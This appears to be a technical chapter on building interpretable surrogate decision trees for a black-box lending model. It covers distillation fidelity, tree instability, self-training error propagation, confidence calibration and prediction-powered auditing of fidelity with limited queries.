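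*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fits a readable surrogate to a model that labels images. A tree over raw pixels would be unreadable, so the surrogate compresses each image into a few values, called concepts, and passes these to a small tree. A decoder turns concept values back into an image. After an initial round of training, *SurroCBM* samples new concept values, decodes them into images, labels the images with f and trains the surrogate further on them. Because the labels come from f itself, they are not stand-in labels, even though the surrogate generates the images.

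On images of three-digit numbers, this raised the surrogate's score from 88.2% to 94.5% when f's task was to determine whether two digits matched, and from 51.6% to 73.2% when it was to add all three. Pan and colleagues call the score accuracy but don't make clear whether it measures agreement with f or with the true answer. They report larger improvements in fidelity when training data were limited, as one would expect if the extra images were making up for too few queries. The tree for the addition task remained poor even with 27 nodes.

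### When more labels do not close the gap

Poor fitting is hard to isolate because the analyst rarely knows whether a better model of the same size exists. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by training neural students with the same design as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, a small student given enough extra images matched its teacher on over 99% of test images.

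On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a larger network did much worse. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training set. Agreement with the teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80% even with the largest set. Agreement on the training images fell to 95% because the enlarged set was harder to match. In other experiments, where the teacher combined several networks, neither more varied altered images nor photographs the teacher had never seen raised test agreement above about 86%.

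They then looked for the cause in a smaller network. The student matched its teacher on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When they started the student's weights close enough to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%. When they started the weights further away, training settled on a worse solution. Ordinary training therefore failed to find a perfect copy even though one existed.

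A student with low training fidelity may still be worth keeping. When Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, flips and colour changes, training agreement was lower than under any other alteration (60% in one setup), but test agreement was higher than under some gentler ones. Analysts should therefore choose between surrogates by held-out fidelity and use training fidelity to work out what went wrong.

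They also trained a second student on a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Its agreement was often nearly as high as that of the student trained to imitate the first teacher, because all the models were right about the same easy images. Surrogate studies would do well to include a similar check. The lender, for example, could fit a tree of the same size to repayment records. If that tree matched f on 88% of applications, a surrogate's 90% agreement would be little evidence that it had captured how f in particular decides.

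Later work has not removed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found it at every amount of training data tested. Cui and Pei distilled 1,000 students at each of several levels of noise in the teacher's answers. Disagreement among the students grew in proportion to the noise for linear models and faster than proportionally for neural networks.

These figures shouldn't be carried over to trees, because none of the students was a tree and most tree-growing algorithms don't use the gradual weight adjustments that got stuck here. But tree-growing algorithms can fail in another way, because they usually pick splits one at a time. Suppose that f approves small short-term loans and large long-term loans and refuses the other two combinations, and that all four are equally common. Splitting on either loan size or term leaves half the applications on each side approved. Neither split reduces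 impurity, so an algorithm that stops when no split helps returns a single leaf that matches f half the time. A tree with three tests would match f on every application, and the algorithm could find it by looking two splits ahead, but not by making more queries.

### Size against fidelity

A larger tree reduces the loss from simplicity but needs more labels. At depth six, the lender's tree could have 64 leaves, with fewer than 16 training labels in each on average, and an explanation could contain six conditions. The lender could instead split only the leaves with low fidelity. State and colleagues note that a surrogate tree gives an estimate of fidelity at each leaf, which is the share of inputs there for which f gives the same answer as the leaf. This estimate is somewhat too high when it comes from the training labels, but a leaf at 65% is still a better candidate for another split than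 one at 98%.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared simple and complex local surrogates. To explain a neural network's output on one input, they queried the network on random variations of that input and fitted a surrogate to the outputs. They tried a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree, which replaces a tree's hard yes-or-no tests with gradual ones and adjusts them all together. They measured fidelity by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average. The figures in brackets measure stability, the similarity of the explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that all runs rank and weight the features alike.

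| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 (0.999) | 0.890 (0.999) | 0.960 (0.973) |
| Digits | 0.243 (0.980) | 0.440 (0.961) | 0.577 (0.816) |
| Diabetes | 0.886 (0.999) | 0.562 (0.999) | 0.920 (0.998) |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 (0.998) | 0.506 (0.996) | 0.713 (0.990) |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets tested, but on Ames Housing the linear model beat both kinds of tree. A more flexible surrogate therefore doesn't always match the black box more closely, even within a small neighbourhood. The neural tree is also harder to read than an ordinary one. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a reader can still trace a path from root to leaf, but because the tests are gradual, several leaves contribute to the output and no single path fully explains it.

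Some apparent failures of simple surrogates come from the choice of inputs. LIME, the standard local method, spreads its made-up inputs widely and gives the distant ones less weight. LEMON also fits a linear surrogate, but it draws inputs only from a ball around the case to be explained. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) compared both with a new method that samples as LEMON does but fits a surrogate made of joined straight-line pieces. LEMON's typical distance from the black box's output was 47% lower than LIME's, and the new method's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The change in sampling therefore reduced error more than the richer surrogate did, and it made the explanation no harder to read.

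### Equal fidelity, different rules

Two trees can match f equally often and still give an applicant different reasons. Suppose one split at a node would disagree with f on 10% of inputs and another on 11%, with both wrong on the same 5%. With 125 labels at the node, the worse split would look better by chance about a third of the time. With 12,500 labels, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. Choosing the worse split lowers fidelity at that node by one percentage point, but it changes the condition that applicants read and usually every split below it.

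Two trees that each have 90% fidelity to the lender's model f can disagree with each other on up to 20% of applications. Even where both correctly predict f's refusal, one may use debt and the other time in the job. Held-out fidelity can't show which of these f uses.

Extracted trees become more consistent with more queries, but slowly. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and counted how often two trees had the same test, with the same threshold, in the same position. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of the tests matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the matches rose to 67% and 25%. This measure is strict, since it counts "older than 50" and "older than 51" as different tests, but a third of the tests still differed between trees with ten times as many samples.

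Zhou and Hooker's *Approximation Trees* (2018) addresses how to make distilled trees statistically stable. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) tested approximation trees limited to a depth of three by repeating the fit 100 times, and found no stable structure on breast-cancer data. It suggests that the trees are unstable because each split depends on the ones before it.

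A surrogate's explanations can also be stable without being faithful. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments, the linear surrogate for California Housing gave almost exactly the same explanation on every run but matched the black box poorly. They argue that a little variation may even raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That could be true for an analyst who compares many runs, but an applicant receives the explanation from only one.

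The lender can check its tree's stability without further queries by drawing 1,000 labelled applications at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 it already has, refitting the tree, and doing this a hundred times. A condition that appears in 95 of the refitted trees is unlikely to be an accident of which applications the lender queried. If a condition appears in only 40, the lender should not put it in a refusal letter based on the tree's fidelity alone.

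## Extending the labels by self-training, and how errors spread

Apart from its 400 audit queries, the lender has 1,000 applications that f has labelled and 19,000 that it has not. Self-training labels the unlabelled applications with the surrogate's own predictions. These pseudo-labels count as wrong wherever they differ from f(x).

### The loop and its variants

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues set out the procedure in their survey *Self-Training*. With f supplying the first labels, it runs as follows:

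1. Fit g to the inputs that f has labelled.
2. Have g label the remaining inputs and report its confidence in each label.
3. Accept the labels that pass a test, usually a minimum confidence.
4. Refit g to f's labels and the accepted labels together.
5. Repeat until no inputs are left or no label passes.

The simplest way to select pseudo-labels is to set a fixed confidence threshold, such as 95%. *CoVar* (2026) describes this method as excluding inputs below the threshold from the training loss. Other methods accept a set proportion of the most confident labels and increase that proportion each round. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies too much on the model's confidence, which can be biased when the model has learned from few labels.

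Confidence estimates are a particular problem when trees are used in self-training. A tree's confidence is the share of training labels in a leaf that agree with the leaf's prediction, so every applicant in the leaf gets the same figure. Tanha, van Someren and Afsarmanesh (2015) found in *Semi-supervised self-training for decision tree classifiers* that standard trees are not effective in self-training, mainly because these estimates are unreliable. If a leaf has five labels, all "approve", the tree is 100% confident. But even if f approved only 80% of the applicants who reach that leaf, all five labels would be "approve" about a third of the time. A common fix is to add one imaginary label of each kind, which lowers the confidence to 6/7, or 86%.

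The self-training loop works with any learning algorithm, as Kim, Kim and Song (2023) point out in *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data*. They adjust confidence so that pseudo-labels in dense regions of the data count as more reliable. For the lender, that would probably favour salaried applicants, for whom g already imitates the black box well.

Soft labels record g's confidence as well as its answer. Suppose a leaf contains 50 applications labelled by f, 48 "approve" and 2 "refuse", and 400 unlabelled applications reach it. If g labels all 400 "approve", the leaf's confidence rises from 96% to 448/450, or 99.6%, although the lender has learned nothing new about f. With soft labels, each of the 400 counts as 96% "approve" and 4% "refuse", so the confidence stays at 96%. But the leaf still has 450 labels instead of 50, so a rule against splitting small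 leaves would no longer prevent the software from splitting it.

*Self-labeled techniques for semi-supervised learning* notes that plain self-training assumes a model's own predictions tend to be correct. Co-training uses two models that label inputs for each other. It assumes that the features split into two views that are independent given the label, and that either view is enough to predict it. The lender could fit one tree to the application form and another to the credit history. But if f compares income from the form with debts from the credit history, neither tree can predict f well. The lender would also need to fit a final tree to all the features, because each co-trained tree describes f using only one view.

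Consistency training requires a model to give the same output when the analyst alters an input slightly, for example by cropping an image or changing an income by 1%. With a neural network, the analyst adds a penalty for changes in output. Ordinary tree learners have no such penalty, but the analyst can train them on altered copies of each application with the original's label. That label will be wrong for any copy whose alteration changes f's decision, for example by moving the applicant across f's cutoff of two years in the job.

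A tree can also use unlabelled inputs while it grows. *Semi-supervised Predictive Clustering Trees for (Hierarchical) Multi-label Classification* (2022) found that such trees were somewhat larger on average than trees grown from labelled inputs alone. In an example with 100 labelled inputs, the two kinds of tree had the same features at the top but split them at different points. Refusal letters based on those top splits would give the same reasons but different cut-offs.

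### Two rounds of self-training

Suppose the lender accepts g's 8,000 most confident labels in the first round, refits g, and accepts all its remaining labels in the second.

| Labels from | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| g, round one | 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| g, round two | 11,000 | 760 | 6.9% |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

The error rate more than doubles in the second round because the first round labeled the easier applications. The refitted g has also learned from 240 wrong labels.

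This example favors self-training. The tree from the earlier sections matches f on 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones, so in a single pass it would mislabel about 1,900 of the 19,000 applications, about 760 from salaried applicants and 1,140 from self-employed ones. Two rounds of self-training nearly halved that total.

But suppose 850 of the 1,000 remaining errors are on the 4,000 self-employed applicants. Then 21% of that group's labels are wrong, compared with about 1% for salaried applicants. Self-training has removed four fifths of the errors on salaried applicants but only a quarter of those on the self-employed. A lender that looked only at the 5% average error rate would miss this difference.

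The wrong labels can also outnumber f's correct ones. Suppose all 850 wrong labels belong to self-employed applicants with young businesses, whom f always refuses. The first tree approved them because it had put them in a leaf with applicants whom f approves. If the lender chose its queries at random, f has labelled about 45 applicants of this kind, all "refuse". A tree trained only on f's labels would refuse these applicants if it gave them their own leaf. After self-training, that leaf would contain about 45 correct labels and 850 wrong ones, so the tree would approve everyone in it.

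Giving f's labels more weight reduces the damage. In Amini and colleagues' version of the loop, the training loss is the average loss on the original labels plus γ times the average loss on the pseudo-labels. With γ = 1, each of f's 1,000 labels weighs as much as 19 pseudo-labels, so the 45 refusals have a total weight of 855, against 850 for the opposing pseudo-labels. Halving γ gives the refusals about twice the weight of the opposing pseudo-labels, but it also reduces whatever benefit the pseudo-labels bring elsewhere.

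Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, measured this kind of harm in a simulation with 20 true labels and 1,000 pseudo-labels. The labeller was as good as possible for 80% of the inputs and biased for the rest, the minority group. On that group, a model trained on both sets of labels did worse than one trained on the 20 true labels alone. The models were trained to predict the true value instead of a black box's output, but bad labels can outweigh good ones in the same way whatever the target is.

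### Why a confidence threshold does not remove confirmation bias

Confidence thresholds exclude low-confidence labels, and *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes them as a way to mitigate confirmation bias, the tendency of self-training to entrench a model's errors. But a threshold doesn't exclude errors that g makes confidently. The leaf with 48 approvals and two refusals passes a 95% threshold, yet f would refuse about 16 of the 400 applicants whom g then labels "approve". Adding those labels to the training set reduces f's two refusals from 4% of the leaf to 0.4%, so there is even less reason to split it.

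Self-training gives no reason to change a surrogate that already fits its labels as well as possible. Suppose g is the tree of its size that best matches f's 1,000 labels. Because g also matches every label it has produced itself, no tree of that size can fit the enlarged set better, and g remains a best fit however many rounds the lender runs. A confidence threshold only changes which of g's labels are added to the training set. Training agreement rises even though g has not changed. If g matches f on 92% of the 1,000 queried applications and then labels another 19,000 itself, it matches (920 + 19,000)/20,000 = 99.6% of the enlarged set.

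In practice, tree learners rarely find the best fit, so a refitted tree may differ from the last one and may be better or worse. A linear model that outputs probabilities can also change, because training on hard labels pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. Kage and colleagues relate this to Lee's argument that pseudo-labelling widens the margin around the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different outputs. *Self-Training* (2022), an earlier version of Amini and colleagues' survey, describes proofs that self-training does not make an initial linear classifier worse under certain assumptions.

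Thresholds also tend to admit labels that add little to training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) reports that labels accepted at 95% confidence were 94.6% accurate when 1% of the images had true labels, and 97.7% accurate when 40% did. But most were for images the model already classified confidently, and the study identifies this, more than wrong labels, as the main limitation of pseudo-labelling. A small tree has the same problem, because the applications that could improve its splits are the ones it classifies with the least confidence.

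Language models trained on their own answers show a similar feedback loop. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method that treats a model's most common answer to a question as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often, so its majority is larger in the next round. The most common answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

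### When self-training provably helps

If g's labels contain no new information about f, any improvement must come from an assumption about how labels relate to inputs. The usual assumption is that inputs form clusters, most inputs in a cluster share a label, and boundaries between labels run through regions with few inputs.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this idea into a theorem. They call two inputs neighbours if small alterations can turn both into the same input. They then make two main assumptions:

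- **Expansion.** Take any sufficiently small set of inputs from one class. The set and its neighbours in that class together are at least c times as large as the set, where c is greater than 3.
- **Separation.** Small alterations can carry at most a share μ of inputs across a class boundary.

The labeller must also be wrong on fewer than a third of the inputs in every class, and c can be no larger than 1 divided by its worst error rate in any class. The new model minimises a combination of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency under small alterations. Its error then satisfies

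new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labeller's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 5, the new error is at most 2.5μ plus half the labeller's error. If the labeller is wrong on 10% of inputs and μ is zero, the new model is wrong on at most 5%. With the same labeller, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement if μ is 2% or more.

For example, suppose the labeller has wrongly marked 100 members of a class. With c = 5, they have at least 400 neighbours in the same class, and suppose these are all labelled correctly. A model that treats neighbours alike must give all 500 the same label. The correct label contradicts 100 pseudo-labels and the wrong one contradicts 400, so the model that best fits the pseudo-labels gives the correct one.

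Wei and colleagues prove their theorem for true classes, but the proof only requires each input to have exactly one label. The black box f gives each application one decision, so f(x) can replace the true label. The theorem then becomes a guarantee about fidelity, provided f's decisions satisfy the same assumptions.

Those assumptions are less plausible for f than for natural classes. Few photographs are halfway between a cat and a dog, but if a vendor sets its cut-off so that f refuses 30% of applicants, many applicants may score close to the cut-off. A rule that refuses anyone with less than two years in the job separates applicants with 23 months from those with 25, even if both are common. In such cases μ is large and the guarantee is weak.

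Isolated, unusual decisions by f cause a worse problem. Suppose f refuses 100 applicants whose 400 neighbours it approves. These refusals have too few neighbours with the same label, which violates expansion, and too many with a different one, which violates separation. A model that treats all 500 alike will approve them, because this contradicts only 100 labels rather than 400. This happens even if f supplied every label. Consistency training therefore removes the kind of decision that an auditor might want to find.

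The lender can partly check whether the theorem applies. Under the expansion assumption, a lemma in the proof limits how often any classifier can disagree with f. For g, the limit is c/(c − 1) times the share of inputs on which a small alteration changes g's output. The lender can measure that share without querying f, and since c is greater than 3, c/(c − 1) is less than 1.5. If small alterations change g's answer on 4% of applications, g should disagree with f on less than 6%. If an audit finds 10% disagreement, the theorem's conditions don't hold, and the theorem gives no reason to expect self-training to help.

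Even when its conditions hold, the theorem applies to the model that best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against consistency. A tree with 16 leaves may be too simple to be that model, and plain self-training has no consistency requirement. Wei and colleagues also cover labellers trained on inputs from a different distribution. A later section covers self-training under gradual shift.

### Errors that are uncorrelated with the features

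Some wrong labels do little harm because they don't follow any pattern the model can learn. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model predicts readable concepts, such as "red" or "striped", from an image, then predicts the image's class from those concepts. In the post-hoc version, the analyst adds the concept layer to an already trained network. Few datasets have concept labels, so analysts often use a vision-language model to generate them.

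Write c(x) for the true concept label, c̃(x) for the machine-made one and φ(x) for the network's internal features. For generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, imperfect labels lead to the right concept layer if

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) × φ(x)] = 0

The labels can be wrong as long as their signed errors are uncorrelated with every feature. A vision-language model that reports a boat whenever it detects water violates this condition because its errors depend on whether it detects water.

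Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic images with known concepts. They measured how often the concept layer predicted the true concepts, and how often the correct rule for combining concepts then gave the right class:

| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct under the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 54% |
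| DINOv3 | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

When they trained the final classifier instead of fixing its rule, it was at least 99% accurate in all four cases, so its accuracy did not reveal the bad concept layers.

They call a concept layer faithful if its outputs match the true concepts as closely as possible, which is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness. They also compared the direction in feature space that each layer used for a concept with the true direction. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the layer trained on randomly corrupted labels scored 0.02, about the same as the layers trained on machine-made labels. That layer predicted the concepts well, but this is weak evidence that it used the right features.

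The condition also applies directly to a logistic-regression surrogate, with f's decision as the true label and the stand-in label as the machine-made one. The lender's 1,000 errors are far from meeting it. If all 850 errors on self-employed applicants are "approve" where f's decision is "refuse", and the 150 on salaried applicants are split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, the correlation between the errors and self-employment is about 0.39. The surrogate would then understate how much self-employment counts against applicants in f.

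A tree can learn errors in the pseudo-labels even when those errors are uncorrelated with each feature. Suppose the labels are too lenient for young self-employed and older salaried applicants, and too strict by the same amount for young salaried and older self-employed applicants. If the four groups are the same size, the errors are uncorrelated with both age and employment. But a tree that splits on both features will learn all four errors, because it fits each group separately.

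Completely random errors carry over to the tree by making the best split harder to identify. Suppose every label has the same probability e of being wrong, regardless of the applicant. In a node where f refuses a share p of applicants, the expected share of refusals among the labels is e + (1 − 2e)p. This multiplies the reduction in Gini impurity from any split by (1 − 2e)². With e = 25%, every split keeps a quarter of its original reduction, so the best split is still the best. However, the differences between splits are smaller, so more labels are needed to identify the best one.

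By contrast, the errors in stand-in labels from g follow g's own splits. If g approves everyone who meets a leaf's conditions, every error in that leaf is an applicant whom f refuses. A new tree can reproduce these errors exactly by making the same splits. Labels from a different model may follow g's structure less closely, but that model's errors can have their own patterns, as the vision-language models' errors did.

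### Calibrating the threshold

A confidence threshold is more trustworthy if the analyst sets it by checking labels instead of trusting the model's own confidence. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that use labelled validation data to find a confidence level above which a model's labels are accurate enough. It shows that even a seemingly bad model can accurately label a reasonable part of the data, but that guaranteeing this accuracy may require a prohibitive amount of validation data.

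To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the labels in a leaf match f, the lender needs to check 59 random applications from that leaf and find no disagreements. It can't use applications that it used to fit the tree. A tree with 16 leaves would need 944 such checks, nearly the whole training budget, and any disagreement would raise the number.

Better confidence scores let self-training accept more pseudo-labels at the same error rate. *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) learns a confidence function and reports that it does better than common confidence scores and calibration methods. Other recent methods set thresholds separately for each class. *DiCaP* (2025) uses labelled data to set two thresholds per class, which divide predictions into confident yes, confident no and uncertain. *ThreshGuide* (2026) calibrates its thresholds on labelled medical scans, where predictions can be checked, and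 updates them as the model learns.

The lender's classes are "approve" and "refuse", but the errors are concentrated among self-employed applicants. A threshold for "approve" would average over their poor labels and the accurate ones for salaried applicants. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) makes this problem precise by distinguishing marginal from conditional calibration. Marginal calibration requires confidence to match accuracy only on average over all inputs, while conditional calibration requires them to match for every combination of the relevant features. Standard calibration methods aim only for marginal calibration.

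If g gave every label in the two-round example 95% confidence, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on average, yet right for only about 79% of the self-employed. Kurbucz recommends testing for this on labelled data by regressing the true label on the confidence score and the other features. If the other features still help to predict the label, the scores are not conditionally calibrated. The lender could run this test on applications it kept out of the fitting, with f's decisions as the true labels.

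Kurbucz also shows that thresholding probabilities can bias later calculations. Suppose a classifier correctly gives half the inputs a 90% chance of belonging to a group and the other half a 10% chance. An analyst who converts these to hard labels and compares outcomes between the groups will find only 80% of the true difference, because a tenth of each labelled group belongs in the other. Using the probabilities in a suitable estimator avoids this bias. His result concerns labels used to explain a further outcome, so it would apply, for example, if the lender compared later complaints from applicants whom f approved and refused. It does not show that soft labels make a surrogate more faithful.

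### Correcting for the surrogate's errors

Instead of filtering g's labels, the analyst can estimate their bias and subtract it. Shoham and colleagues use a training loss that, in the lender's case, would be

loss on f's labels + λ × (loss on g's labels for unlabelled inputs − loss on g's labels for the inputs f labelled)

The subtracted term cancels the bias of g's labels on average, if both sets of inputs come from the same distribution. The weight λ ranges from 0, where g's labels have no effect, to 1. Shoham and colleagues adjust λ during training, which in their simulation tended to give the lowest error on the minority group, especially when the pseudo-labels were very biased.

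The same idea can correct a proportion. Suppose g refuses 30% of the unlabelled self-employed applicants. Among the 200 self-employed applicants whom f has labelled, f refuses 50% and g refuses 32%. The corrected estimate of f's refusal rate for the group is 30% + (50% − 32%) = 48%.

This correction requires a labeller that has not learned from the inputs used to check it. *Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) states this as an assumption of its own version of the method. A self-trained surrogate violates this assumption. If g matches f on 92% of the applications it was fitted to and 90% of new ones, the correction will be too small. The lender could fit the labeller to half of f's labels and use the other half for the correction, but this leaves fewer labels for each task. Both papers test linear models and neural networks.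 A tree learner would have to correct the label counts at each possible split, an extension that neither paper tests.

The correction also helps little where g often disagrees with f. With 200 labels from f and 30% disagreement, the corrected refusal rate for the self-employed has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 using the 200 labels alone. Among salaried applicants, where g and f disagree on only 5%, the correction roughly halves the standard error if f refuses 30% of them.

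## Auditing agreement with few queries to the black box

After two rounds of self-training, every application in the lender's pool has a label, and about 5% of those labels differ from f's decisions. Suppose the lender fits a final tree of depth four, g, to all the labels and it matches 92% of them. The tree's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with f, may be higher or lower than 92%, because most of the labels are stand-ins for f's decisions.

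### What agreement with stand-in labels implies

Write a for the share of stand-in labels that g matches and e for the share that differ from f. By the triangle inequality,

a − e ≤ fidelity ≤ a + e

with the limits capped at 0 and 1. The lender's fidelity is therefore between 87% and 97%.

With only two possible outputs, the exact value depends on how many of the wrong labels g copies. Where a label is wrong, g must match either the label or f, and can't match both. If c is the share of wrong labels that g copies, then

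fidelity = a − ce + (1 − c)e = a − (2c − 1)e

Fidelity is 87% if g copies every wrong label and 97% if it copies none. Fidelity equals the reported 92% only if g copies exactly half of them.

An analyst who knows e but not c might assume that the errors in the labels are independent of g's errors. Let δ be the rate at which g disagrees with f, whether or not the label is right. Then g contradicts a label when exactly one of them departs from f:

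1 − a = δ(1 − e) + (1 − δ)e

Solving for δ gives

δ = (1 − a − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.033

which implies a fidelity of 96.7%.

Suppose the true figure is 90%. Then 0.90 = 0.92 − (2c − 1) × 0.05, so 2c − 1 = 0.4 and c = 70%. For every 1,000 applications, the counts are:

| | g matches the label | g contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with f | 885 | 65 |
| Label differs from f | 35 | 15 |

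The tree matches 885 + 35 = 920 labels but agrees with f on only 885 + 15 = 900 applications. If the tree's errors were independent of the label errors, it would have copied about two of the 50 wrong labels. It copied 35 because earlier versions of the same tree produced them. The correction is more reasonable when labels are wrong at random, but the lender can't confirm this without querying f.

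Fitting the stand-in labels more closely doesn't guarantee high fidelity to f. Even if g matched all of them, its fidelity would be 1 − e, where e is the share of those labels that differ from f's answers. The lender also needs answers from f to estimate e, and it can use the same answers to measure g's fidelity directly.

### Four hundred fresh queries

The lender draws 400 applications at random from the 19,000 that f has not labelled, queries f on each and counts how often g gives the same answer. If g matches on 360, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of

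1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The interval runs from 87.1% to 92.9%, which rules out the 96.7% that the independence assumption gave.

The lender needs 1.96² × F(1 − F) / m² queries to estimate a fidelity of F to within a margin of m. At 90% fidelity, that is 865 queries for a margin of two percentage points and 3,458 for a margin of one. The size of the pool hardly matters, so 400 queries would be about as informative for two million applications as for 19,000. The formula is unreliable near 100%. If g matched f on all 400 applications, the calculated margin would be zero, but the true fidelity could still be as low as about 99.3%.

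The sample has to be random because the lender wants to know about the whole pool. An audit of only the 8,000 applications that self-training accepted in its first round would make g look better than it is, since those were the applications the first tree found easiest. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives separate definitions for fidelity on a particular set of examples and fidelity under a probability distribution. Random sampling allows the lender to estimate the second from the first. (A later section covers reweighting an audit to represent different inputs.)

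The lender must also avoid using f's audit answers to build the tree, including to prune it or to choose between candidates. Suppose it fits 20 trees that each have 90% fidelity, tests them all on the same 400 applications and reports the best result. If the trees err on different applications, the best score will be nearly 93% on average, purely by luck. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* by dividing each dataset into four parts: 50% to train the black box, 30% to train the explanation, 10% to choose its settings and 10% to test it. If the lender changes its tree after seeing the audit, it must audit the new tree with fresh queries.

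### Combining exact answers with stand-in labels

The audit uses 400 answers from f and ignores the stand-in labels on the other 18,600 applications. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses both. In the lender's case it works as follows:

1. On the 18,600 applications outside the audit, calculate how often g matches the stand-in labels. Suppose the answer is 92%.
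2. On the 400 audited applications, calculate how often g matches the stand-in labels and how often it matches f. Suppose the answers are 92% and 90%.
3. Subtract the difference of two points from the first figure, which gives 90%.

This correction works like the one for f's refusal rate in the previous section, and under the same conditions it is right on average however bad the stand-in labels are. It can also reduce the margin of error. If the 400 applications happen to be unusually easy, g will match both f and the stand-in labels more often than usual, and the subtraction cancels much of that extra agreement.

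The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(V/n + a(1 − a)/N)

where n is 400, N is 18,600 and V is the variance of the difference in step 2, taken application by application. With two possible outputs, that difference is zero wherever the stand-in label is right and either 1 or −1 wherever it is wrong. So V = e − (a − F)², which is 0.05 − 0.0004 = 0.0496. The margin comes to 2.2 points, about what the lender would get from 700 queries without the stand-in labels.

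When N is large, the method beats a plain audit if V is smaller than F(1 − F), the variance in the plain audit. The condition for a gain is therefore

e < F(1 − F) + (a − F)²

In the example, the right-hand side of the condition is 9.04%. If 10% of the stand-in labels were wrong, the margin would be 3.1 points, slightly wider than the 2.9 points from f's answers alone. An old copy of f that differs from the current one on 8% of applications would just meet the condition and give a margin of about 2.8 points.

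As a rule of thumb, the labeller has to imitate f better than g does. Using the tree g as the labeller doesn't improve the audit, because then a = 1 and e = 1 − F, so the two sides of the condition are equal and the estimate is identical to the plain audit's.

#### Choosing how much to trust the stand-in labels

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the contribution of the stand-in labels by a weight λ, like the one that Shoham and colleagues use in training. A weight of 1 gives the original method. The variance is lowest when

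λ = Cov(Z, W) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(W))

where Z is 1 if g matches f on an application and 0 otherwise, and W is the same for g and the stand-in label. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the resulting variance, relative to that of the plain audit, as 1 minus the product of the unaudited share and the squared correlation between Z and W. These are the lender's margins if g matches 90% of f's answers and 92% of the stand-in labels:

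| Stand-in labels wrong | Plain audit | Untuned (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 (λ = 0.76) |
| 10% | ±2.9 | ±3.1 | ±2.7 (λ = 0.43) |

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned method is guaranteed to improve on intervals from the exact labels alone only for large samples, although the abstract of *PPI++* claims that it always does. The analyst estimates λ from the same few exact labels, and errors in that estimate can outweigh the benefit of the stand-in labels. For normally distributed data with unlimited stand-in labels, the tuned method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of exact labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 exact labels and 0.05 with 400. The lender's correlations are 0.70 and 0.39 in the two rows of the table, so it would probably gain in both cases, but the threshold is only a guide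 here because the lender's data are yes-or-no answers.

Mani and colleagues also find that estimating λ and fidelity from the same answers introduces some bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow. To address this, they estimate λ on half of the answers, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results. For normal data, this raises the correlation needed to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.07 for the lender.

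A lender with both an old copy of f and a set of self-trained labels can use both. In *SADA*, Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each source its own weight and prove that the combined estimate is never less precise than one from the exact labels alone. But the proof for estimates of this kind is about asymptotic variance, so the warning about small samples probably applies here too, and there are more weights to estimate.

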